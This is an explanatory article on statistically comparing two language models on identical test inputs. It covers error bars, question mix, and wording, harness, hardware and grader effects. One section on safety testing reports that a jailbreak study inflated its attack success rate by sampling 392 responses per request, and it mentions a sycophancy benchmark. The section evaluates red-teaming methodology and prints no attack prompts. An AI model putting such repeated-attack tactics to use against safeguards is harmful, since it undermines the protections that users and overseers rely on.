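# Comparing two language models on identical test inputs

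## What a comparison of two language models measures

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces written answers to written requests. People who build, buy or regulate these models often need to know which of two is better at some kind of work. They usually give both models the same test and compare their average scores. Researchers call a published test of this kind a benchmark. Some benchmarks contain thousands of short problems, each with one right answer, while others contain a few dozen long tasks, such as fixing a faulty program.

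A test starts with a list of questions, which here can mean quiz items, coding tasks or whole work assignments. The model builds each answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from the likely continuations, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A grader, which may be an answer key, a program or a person, scores each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The model's result is its average score, and the gap between two models is the difference between their averages.

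The gap between two models is the difference between their scores. Interpreting it takes care because chance affects both which questions are chosen and how the models answer them, and because two people who quote the same gap may be making quite different claims.

### How large a gap chance can produce

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Whether B's lead of two percentage points is meaningful depends on how much such averages vary by chance.

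The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. A has fifty 1s and fifty 0s, so the mean is 0.5, every score lies 0.5 from it, and the variance is 0.25. (When scores are 0 or 1, the variance is also the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones.) The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. For an average, it equals the square root of the variance divided by the number of questions, here √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or five points. If A's long-run average on such questions is 50%, its average on a new set of 100 will typically be about five points above or below that. B's standard error is practically the same.

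The gap also has a standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the textbook formulas for language-model tests. When the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the gap, here from −12 to +16 points. If researchers repeated the comparison many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they computed this way would contain the true gap.

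By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant when its 95% interval excludes zero. This gap is far from significant, since two models of exactly equal ability would show a gap of two points or more, in either direction, more than three times in four. This does not prove that A and B are equal, because the interval also includes a ten-point lead for B.

Real models tend to fail on the same questions, but the calculation so far has assumed that their results are unrelated. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Suppose A and B are both right on 38 of the questions, A alone on 12, B alone on 14, and neither on the remaining 36. If their results were unrelated, we would expect about 26 shared successes. The correlation here is about 0.5. A paired comparison, which subtracts the two models' scores question by question before averaging,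 therefore reduces the standard error of the gap to 5.1 points. The interval narrows to −8 to +12, which still includes zero.

### These questions, or questions like them

Wang then supposes that both models are perfectly consistent, so that each gives the same answer to a question every time. Rerunning the test will always give 50 and 52, so B is better by exactly two on these 100 questions. The wide interval is still correct, because it concerns the questions that could have been on the test but were not.

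Miller states explicitly that such intervals assume the questions are a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population", and that the researcher wants to learn about the skill the whole population would measure. Someone who cares only about the questions in the test doesn't need this assumption.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. NIST's summary, *New Report*, leaves the choice between them to evaluators, who should state it openly. It also notes that evaluators often treat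 a benchmark as representative of something larger, which makes generalized accuracy the reasonable target for them.

The choice changes the error bar because the two targets are exposed to different kinds of chance. Answer noise is variation from a model answering the same question differently on different runs. Question noise is variation from which questions happened to be in the test. (Wang's terms are prediction noise and data noise.) A standard result, the law of total variance, ties them together:

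total variance = variance of the model's expected score from question to question + average variance of its score on a single question

The term before the plus sign is question noise, and the term after it is answer noise. Only answer noise affects a comparison on a fixed list of questions, but both affect a comparison meant to cover the wider population of questions.

Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly across questions, from 0 to 1. These chances have a variance of 1/12. On a question where the chance is q, the score has variance q(1 − q), which averages 1/6 over all values of q. The sum is 1/4, the same 0.25 as for model A above, because the total variance of 0-or-1 scores depends only on their mean. Models with the same mean can still differ in how that total splits between the two parts. The table applies the same arithmetic to three models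 that each average 50% on 100 questions, answering each question once.

| Behaviour of the model | Standard error from answer noise | Standard error from question noise | 95% error bar, these questions | 95% error bar, wider population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 0 | 5.0 points | none | ±9.8 points |
| Success chances spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 4.1 points | 2.9 points | ±8.0 points | ±9.8 points |
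| A coin flip on every question | 5.0 points | 0 | ±9.8 points | ±9.8 points |

The error bar for the wider population is the same in every row, while the error bar for the fixed list can be anything from zero up to that size. The ordinary formula divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST reports that it therefore gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, it is correct to report both that one model did better on the benchmark and that the results show no significant difference on the wider population of questions.

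Real tests also differ in where their noise comes from. The models that NIST tested averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. In "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. In "Formal Fallacies", where the model must judge whether a logical argument is valid, the models were less consistent on each question, but their average scores varied less between questions. With equal averages and equal numbers of questions, the penguin results would therefore give a more precise estimate of performance on the existing questions, but would lose more precision when used to estimate performance on new ones.

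Keller and colleagues recommend estimating the split with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together and treats the difficulties as random draws. When they tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, the averages were similar to those from simpler methods and the intervals were narrower, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

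### The dispute over Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of fewer than 100 hard, realistic tasks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools as well as answering in text. The agents carry out the tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. According to Wang, the benchmark's builders based their confidence intervals on how much results varied between repeated runs of the same tasks. That variation reflects only answer noise, not how results would differ on another set of tasks, and Wang calls the intervals "incorrect".

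In NIST's terms, that verdict needs a qualifier. Intervals built from repeated runs can be sound for benchmark accuracy, but they are wrong when readers take the ranking to cover agents' command-line work in general. Most people do read leaderboards that way, and on that reading Wang is right. Wang's argument rests on the same point, that on most tests people care about an underlying ability and hardly at all about the particular questions.

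Repeated runs can make the misreading worse, because the published error bar shrinks while omitting a larger share of the real uncertainty. Averaging 25 runs per question for the model in the middle row of the table cuts its error bar for the fixed list from ±8.0 to ±1.6 points. The error bar for the wider population falls only to ±5.9, because more runs don't reduce the question noise.

How much this matters for a gap between two agents, as opposed to one agent's average, has to be measured. When both agents take the same test, subtracting their scores cancels the difficulty they share, and the remaining question noise comes from questions that suit one agent better than the other. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that question noise in the gap was typically less than half the size of answer noise, measured in standard errors. At that ratio, an interval that ignores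 question noise is too short by about a tenth, which would worry few readers. Assuming the same ratio for Terminal-Bench would be rash. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that question noise was larger than answer noise for models run at a low temperature, a setting that makes their choice of words less random.

Wang accepts that a fixed list is sometimes the right target. If an authority publishes all the questions of a driving theory test, a learner only has to answer those questions, and nobody needs to estimate performance on others. The same goes for a famous open problem such as P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If a model settled it, that single result would be enough, with no need for a larger sample of problems.

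Wang argues that this exception doesn't make a few dozen tasks enough for an agent benchmark, even if the tasks are hard and an agent can't pass them by guessing. A success is that informative only when everyone expects failure, and on such problems the usual result is failure, and we learn almost nothing from it. Once agents solve a fair share of the tasks, "the problems are not that special". If one agent scores 40% and another 60%, for example, which tasks each one happens to pass varies much as lucky guesses do, so the comparison needs the usual number of tasks.

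### A tie on one list and a gap on another

Including question noise widens the error bar to cover similar questions, but no one has a list of all possible questions to sample from, and it is hard to judge how similar questions are by reading them. NIST found that people's difficulty labels for GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Results from a sample of one population also may not hold for another.

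A comparison from November 2026 shows that the gap between two models can differ greatly from one population of test inputs to another. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the index with 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

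An index can hide such differences by averaging over them. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the overall scores of the two models' predecessors by field. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The near-tie overall therefore depended partly on the relative weight of mathematics and programming in the index.

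Epoch's result also does not establish that Fable 5.2 is better at real work in general. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of 206 professional tasks. They picked fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and left out others, such as government and real estate. They judged Astra to be bad at software engineering even though it ranked first overall.

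Some of the 17 points may also be due to chance. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round of the same project, which had 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research planning. Each task came with about the context a new employee would get, and allowed one attempt and no human help. With so few tasks, whether a 17-point lead is statistically significant depends on how much the difference between the two models varies from task to task. If the standard deviation of that difference is 20 points, the 95% interval extends about 12 points to either side of the lead, which is therefore significant. If it is 30 points, the interval extends about 18 points to either side, and the lead is not significant.

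The task list changes as models improve. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. The remaining tasks are therefore weighted towards work that models cannot yet do, and an average over them understates how much of Epoch's work a model could take on.

The grading matters as much as the tasks. In the October round, a score of 65% meant that a model's output met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. Hong and colleagues stress that such a result is still a failed task and that a human would have to revise the output. In November, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. If Hong had scored each task 1 for meeting that standard and 0 otherwise, the two leading models would have tied at zero.

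## Why both models should get the same questions

Giving two models the same questions ensures that neither gets an easier test. It doesn't determine which questions to use, though, and two tests can have different winners even if both models answer every question on both tests.

### What makes up a score

We can write a model's score on one question as the sum of five parts:

score = general level + model's ability + question's difficulty + fit + chance

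The general level is the average score over all models and questions in the comparison. Ability is how far a model's average lies above or below that level. Difficulty is how far the average score on a question lies above or below it, so an easy question has a positive value. Fit is how much better or worse a model does on a question than you would expect from its ability and the question's difficulty. Chance is the answer noise described earlier.

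Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, uses almost the same sum to compare any number of models on one test, but combines fit and chance in a single term. If a strong model misses an easy question, the question may not suit it or the run may have been unlucky, and only repeated runs can show which. For a similar reason, Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected every grade three times when studying tests in which language models grade the answers. At first 99.8% of the repeats were worthless because the service that ran the models had stored its earlier responses and returned exact copies. If this had gone unnoticed, chance would have appeared to play no part in the grades.

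The argument for identical questions has three premises:

1. A score is the sum of these five parts.
2. A question's difficulty is the same whichever model answers it.
3. A gap should tell us about the models, and not about which of them had the easier questions.

Suppose both models answer the same questions. The general level and the average difficulty are then the same in both averages, and they disappear when we subtract one average from the other:

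gap = difference in ability + difference in average fit + difference in average chance

If the models answer different questions, the gap also contains the difference in average difficulty between the two sets.

By definition, scores add up this way and both models face the same difficulty. Fit is whatever remains of a score after the other parts are accounted for, so a question that only one model does badly on counts as moderately difficult and a poor fit for that model. The premise about what a gap should measure holds for anyone choosing between two models. But someone who needs to know whether either model is good enough also needs to know how hard the questions were, and subtracting the scores removes that information.

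Generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement for estimating how far scores carry over to other test conditions, makes the same distinction. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that researchers who want a ranking count as error only the effects that change the order of the scores, while those who want to judge absolute levels must also count the effects that shift every score by the same amount.

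### Two exams and two random halves

Wang gives the standard example of what goes wrong when two models get different questions. Model A scores 50% on this year's exam, and model B scores 60% on last year's. If last year's exam was eight points easier, B is only two points better, and if it was 15 points easier, A is better. We can't tell from the two scores alone which is the case. If B had scored 60% on this year's exam, an easier exam could not explain its lead.

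Wang assumes that both tests draw their questions from the same pool, so one is easier only by luck, and that luck matters less as the tests get longer. A systematic difference does not shrink with length, and even tests with similar names can differ systematically. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted about 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and other features. More than half of the English MMLU, a widely used test for language models, covers the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of its Korean counterpart covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The gap between one model's score on the English test and another's on the Korean one therefore reflects the subjects as well as the models and the languages.

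A notorious case of comparing scores from different tests involved US Army recruits. By the end of 1918 the Army had tested over 1.7 million men, as Dorans and Cook recount in *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* (2016). Most recruits who read English took the Alpha test, which covered verbal and numerical ability. Those who could not read, or knew too little English, took the Beta test, which used pictures and geometrical designs and had instructions in pantomime. In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham put both sets of results on one "combination scale" and concluded that some racial groups were inherently less intelligent than others. The two tests measured different things, so their scores could not be compared fairly, even with so many men tested.

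Giving the models different questions does not always bias the comparison. If we shuffle a list of questions and give each model a random half, neither is more likely to get the easier half. The gap between their scores is therefore right on average, but any single result depends partly on which questions each model got.

Suppose two equally good models always solve five easy questions and never solve five hard ones. If both answer all ten, both score 50% and the gap is zero. If the ten are split at random, five to each model, one model always gets more easy questions than the other. The gap is 20 points in about 79% of splits, 60 points in about 20%, and 100 points in the remaining 1%. The two models are equally likely to benefit, so these gaps would average out to zero over many splits, but in practice we see only one. The standard error from the split alone is 33 points. With 1,000 questions,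 half of them easy, it falls to about three.

Giving both models the same questions therefore removes this bias, but so does splitting the questions between them at random. Medical researchers rely on random assignment partly because, as Wang points out, they cannot undo a treatment and try again on the same patient. A language model can usually start afresh on any question, so testers can give both models the whole list and avoid the extra noise that a random split adds. The amount of extra noise depends on how strongly the two models' scores are correlated. Random splits are still useful when only one model can answer each request, such as when a company tests a new model on live customers.

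### Opposite winners on identical questions

Even when two models answer the same questions, the mix of questions can suit one model better than the other. Suppose A scores 90 on algebra questions and 50 on writing questions, while B scores 70 and 80. The table shows their averages when both models answer every question on two tests, one with 70% algebra and one with 30%, with writing questions making up the rest.

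| | Algebra | Writing | Test with 70% algebra | Test with 30% algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 78 | 62 |
| Model B | 70 | 80 | 73 | 77 |
| A's lead | +20 | −30 | +5 | −15 |

The winner changes at 60% algebra, where both models score 74. Using more questions would not resolve the disagreement, because a test with ten thousand questions, 70% of them algebra, would only measure A's five-point lead more precisely.

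With an equal mix of algebra and writing as the reference, A averages 70 and B averages 75, so B's ability is five points higher. On algebra, A scores 12.5 points above what ability and difficulty predict, and B scores 12.5 points below. On writing, the reverse is true. Fit therefore moves the gap 25 points towards A on every algebra question and 25 points towards B on every writing question. If 70% of the questions are algebra, fit favours A by ten points on average, which turns A's five-point deficit into a five-point lead. If 30% are algebra, fit favours B by ten points on average, and A trails by 15.

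We chose the reference mix. If we had used 70% algebra, A would have had the higher ability. So neither model is better "overall" until someone decides how much each kind of question should count.

A lead that varies from question to question doesn't always mean the models have different talents. Suppose a strong model gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak model gets 95% and 20%. The lead is 4 percentage points on easy questions and 40 on hard ones, and our sum has to count the difference as fit. But the lead may be smaller on the easy questions only because the weak model had little room to fall behind.

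*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) handles this with an S-shaped curve. The predicted score depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and the curve flattens near 0% and 100%. One capability number per model is enough to reproduce all four percentages. But the curve predicts a higher score for the more capable model on every benchmark, so it cannot describe models like A and B, whose order changes from one benchmark to another. The researchers accept that a single number does not really capture what a model can do, and use one for simplicity.

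Which of two models scores higher can depend on the subject. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 15 publicly downloadable models answered questions in several subjects. In 29.5% of the 105 possible pairs, one model scored higher in science and the other scored higher in art and sports. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since two closely matched models can easily swap places between any two sets of questions. Pairs with nearly equal overall scores had a median gap of 1.24 points overall but typically differed by 4.70 points within a subject. Chance also explains part of that contrast, because the researchers averaged the size of each difference regardless of which model was ahead, so chance differences could not cancel out.

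The mix of questions can also change which model a buyer would pick. On a general mix, Qwen3-Next-80B came first. On questions chosen to match a legal chatbot, which combined legal knowledge with reasoning and free-form answers, the smaller Qwen3-30B overtook it. On questions chosen for a guide to traditional Korean arts, Qwen3-Next-80B stayed first and only lower places changed. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports a larger shift in a ranking based on which answers users preferred. None of the eight Claude models reached the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for one category of prompts.

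Estimates of how much fit matters vary widely. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the fit between a model and an individual task accounted for only 0.1% to 0.4% of the variance in results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the fit between a model and a whole benchmark accounted for about 58.8% of the random variance. Both figures can be right, because a model may do better than expected on every task in one benchmark and worse than expected on every task in another. In that case, the choice of benchmark matters far more than the choice of tasks within it.

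The 58.8% figure is rough because it comes from five models and four benchmarks. The same analysis estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably the models' relative positions would carry over to other test conditions. Without the benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), the estimate was 0.58, with an interval from 0 to 0.87. The ranking could therefore be fairly dependable, or it might not carry over at all.

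### Equal treatment and an equal chance

People often call a comparison fair because both models got the same questions, but specialists in educational testing use the word in more than one sense. For Wollack and Case, who write about running exams in the volume edited by Dorans and Cook, fairness means equal treatment. They would consider it fair to turn away candidates without proper documents, as long as the rule applied to everyone. Zieky, who writes about test design in the same volume, asks that candidates have an equal chance to get a score that supports valid conclusions. That can require unequal treatment, such as giving blind candidates Braille materials when the test isn't meant to measure eyesight.

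The *Code of Fair Testing Practices in Education* (2004), by a joint committee of American professional associations, treats standard conditions as a means of giving everyone a comparable opportunity to show what they know. Standard conditions can fail to do this. Davidson's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (2025) explains that the 2014 edition of the main American testing standards requires scores to mean the same thing for all test takers. A mathematics test written in difficult English fails that requirement even if everyone gets the same questions, because it is partly a reading test for some pupils.

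Giving both models the same questions treats them equally as far as the questions go, but it does not guarantee them an equal chance to show what they know. For example, a chemistry test might require the answer as a single letter. If one model complies and the other works out the right answer but puts it in a paragraph that the grading program cannot read, the second model's score will not reflect its knowledge of chemistry.

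Tests often require skills beyond the one they are meant to measure, and these extra demands may lower weaker models' scores more. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) takes this idea from research on children, where a younger child may fail a test because of its extra demands rather than the ability under study. A model might similarly predict the right word in a sentence but fail when asked to judge that word explicitly. If weaker models lose more points this way, a demanding format exaggerates how far they trail in the ability being tested.

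Whether that is a flaw depends on what the test is for. Zieky notes that even in a mathematics test, English can be relevant if the aim is to predict success in a course taught in English. Similarly, a company whose software accepts only single letters has good reason to count the chemistry model's paragraph as a failure, but a researcher interested in chemistry doesn't. The researcher could give each model its own format, but this would create new opportunities to favour one of them. It is usually better to grade both models with a program that accepts any clear statement of the answer.

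In Zieky's view, luck makes scores less accurate but not unfair, provided that it affects all groups alike. By that standard, splitting the questions randomly between the models is as fair as giving both the same list, and its only fault is the added noise. A difference in scores is not in itself evidence of unfairness either. A's 50 on writing may just mean that A writes badly. But the test would be unfair if someone had chosen the proportion of writing questions to make A lose.

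Even when the questions are worded identically, a comparison can be unfair if other conditions differ. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses an experiment in which people outperformed language models on grammatical agreement between distant words in complex sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none, so some of the human advantage may have come from the preparation.

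### When two rates can be compared at all

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out more general conditions for comparing two rates. They write about safety testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave and report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which they succeed. People use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack method works better. The researchers argue that such a claim is sound if the quantities that the rates estimate are comparable and the rates are valid measurements of those quantities.

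They explain comparability with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. That is some evidence for the new treatment. But if the 65% were measured at two years and the 40% at three, the comparison would be unfair. Some patients die in the third year under any treatment, so the shorter period makes the new treatment look better. A larger trial would not fix this, because it would only give more precise survival rates for two different periods.

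Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, both against the same model. The rival method got one graded response per request, while the study's own method got 392, from which a program picked the one most likely to count as a success. The 89% is therefore close to the rate at which at least one of 392 attempts works.

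Repetition alone can produce a very high success rate. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Even with a 0.1% chance per attempt, it is 32%, slightly more than the rival achieved with a single response. The study's method may still be better, but the 58-point gap does not show that. Using identical requests would not have solved the problem, because the two methods would still have had different numbers of attempts.

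Comparable quantities can still be badly measured, in part because the questions may not test what they are supposed to test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests, some of which asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety, even if every model gets the same ones.

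The grading can also favour one model, even if the same judge grades both. Suppose two models each misbehave on exactly half of the requests, and the judge grades 80% of each model's responses correctly. For one model, it catches 90% of the bad responses but also flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. For the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives 46%. Two equally safe models then appear 14 points apart on identical requests, and adding more requests would not remove the gap.

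In one published study, judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model, since its overall accuracy can hide the difference.

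## What has to match for two inputs to be the same

Two models can be given the same questions, word for word, and still have different inputs. Each question comes with instructions, and software converts the text into a form the model can process. On longer tasks, the model also gets tools, a computer to work on and a usage limit. A difference in any of these can change the gap between the models' scores.

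| Layer | What it includes | Can testers make it equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Question text | Wording, spacing, version of the test | Yes |
| Instructions and examples | Required answer format, request for step-by-step reasoning, solved examples | Yes |
| Chat template and tokens | Markers around each message, division of text into pieces | No, because each family of models has its own |
| Tools and harness | Software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results | Yes, but it may suit one model better |
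| Reasoning effort and token budget | Setting for how much the model thinks, cap on how much it writes | The cap, but effort only in name |
| Time and hardware | Deadline, memory, processors | The limits, but not the models' speed |
| Environment | Files, installed programs, internet access | Yes, if the internet is off |
| Grader | Answer key, test program or judge | Yes, but it may make more errors on one model |

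### Wording and instructions

A change to a question can affect a model's score even if the question still means the same thing. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of eight benchmarks without changing the right answers, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks. They tested two commercial models and six that anyone can download. For each kind of change, they took the variant that lowered scores most and averaged the drop over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos and other word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3 points. Padding the prompt with spaces, line breaks or quotation marks lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point, but lowered the score of the small model Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points.

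Two testers who work from slightly different copies of a benchmark could measure a gap between two models that comes from differences in the text. Using one file prevents this, but they still have to choose which version of the text to use, and that choice can favour one of the models. In *Brittlebench*, making the same single change to the input text for all six downloadable models altered their ranking in 63% of cases.

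That figure counts any change of order, however small, whereas the rank correlations show how much the order changed. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. Spaces around punctuation and split words gave averages of 0.87 to 0.91, which is little more than one swap. Quotation marks and line breaks gave 0.63 to 0.67, about what you get when one model moves three places and three others shift by one place each. These figures are for prompts without solved examples. Adding a few examples made the rankings steadier, but even the mildest changes still altered the order on about half of the benchmarks.

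Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the reordering may come from random variation in the answers. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably makes it look more fragile than it is in normal use.

Instructions vary more than question text does. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond. All four use the same questions and answer options, but some include an instruction to think step by step, and one includes an instruction to give only the final letter. Some prompts begin with a statement that the model is a helpful assistant. The programs' default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

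In one study, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% across different prompts and temperatures. With only 198 questions, these differences were not significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. The exact prompt may matter little when a recent model that reasons at length before answering takes a simple quiz. The same study found that it matters much more on long tasks.

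### Templates, tokens and the route to the model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Each family of models has its own way of splitting. A chat template also adds markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. A model learns one template in training and may do badly with another. The same text can therefore reach two models as slightly different inputs, and the best a tester can do is give each model its own correct template.

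Most testers use a model through a company that hosts it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different companies, keeping everything else the same, and every model's score varied between companies. Some companies returned empty answers or cut answers off early. Requests for gpt-oss that went to Amazon through a reseller arrived without the right reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

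The paper deliberately counted failed requests as wrong answers, which exaggerates the effect compared with a careful test that retries the requests. But a tester who does not check for such failures will blame them on the model. The problem is worst for new models, which people most want to compare, because the companies have had less time to fix their software.

### Tools and the harness

On long tasks, a model works through a harness, the software around it in a test, which many papers call a scaffold. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. The harness also controls what gets dropped when the record of the work grows too long, what happens after an error and when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench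 Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Someone who saw only the scores might think they came from different models.

The effect of a shared harness cancels out of the gap between two models' scores, as question difficulty does, unless the harness helps one model more than the other. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks. The table shows how many of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks two of those models each solved.

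| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −17.5 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −30.2 |

Claude's lead in OpenHands is weak evidence that it is better there, because the lead has a standard error of about nine points if we treat the two results as independent. The change between harnesses is much harder to attribute to chance. Relative to GPT, Claude does 38 points worse in PI than in OpenHands, with a standard error of about 12 points. This is the largest of the six pairwise comparisons among the four harnesses, so it probably overstates the typical effect, but it is still too large to dismiss.

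The run records suggest how such differences arise. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This happened 55 times, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. PI sets no time limit on commands unless the model sets one, and 34 runs ended up waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually sets its own limits, which helps explain why it did well in PI.

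Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, suspect that many reported harness effects are only answer noise. Most studies run each combination of model and harness once, and Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that single-run scores of an unchanged setup can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points. That was on SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which a model must fix a fault in real Python software. (Its tasks increasingly appear in training data, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but researchers still use it widely.)

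Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they switched harnesses and when they only repeated the run. On the larger set of 445 tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were smaller than five points.

Even so, they found exceptions large enough to affect a comparison of models. The harness OpenCode does not let a model continue an answer that has hit the length limit, and Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in it than in the other two harnesses. Its lead over the older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was 8.5 points in Claude Code but only 3.5 in OpenCode.

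*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. This does not establish that harnesses matter little, because the paper estimated one effect per harness across all models. It did not separately estimate how well a harness fits a particular model, which could distort a comparison in a shared harness.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how well two harnesses would agree on the order of the models. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the estimates run from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific results. The low estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models kept the same order in all three harness settings. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested compliance with banking rules, one of four models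 came first in one harness and last in another, though the intervals of neighbouring models overlapped. Assuming either result for a new benchmark without testing a second harness would be a mistake.

### Hardware, environment and grader

An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory and processing power, and a shortage can end a run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a test of this on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Engineers kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

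Raising the limit from the recommended resources to three times that amount cut crashes from 5.8% of runs to 2.1%, but success did not measurably improve, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, crashes fell by only another 1.6 points but success rose by almost four, because the agent could now use methods that had previously run out of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, which fails under tight limits before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory, so a tight limit favours them.

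The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

The six points are a change in one model's score, not the likely error in a gap between two models, because both models would benefit from extra memory on the same machine. Anthropic's engineers found that the effect's size varied among the company's own models, and they did not rigorously test other companies' models. The result matters most when two scores come from different laboratories. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below three points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. It also recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the run, so that a brief peak in memory use does not end the run.

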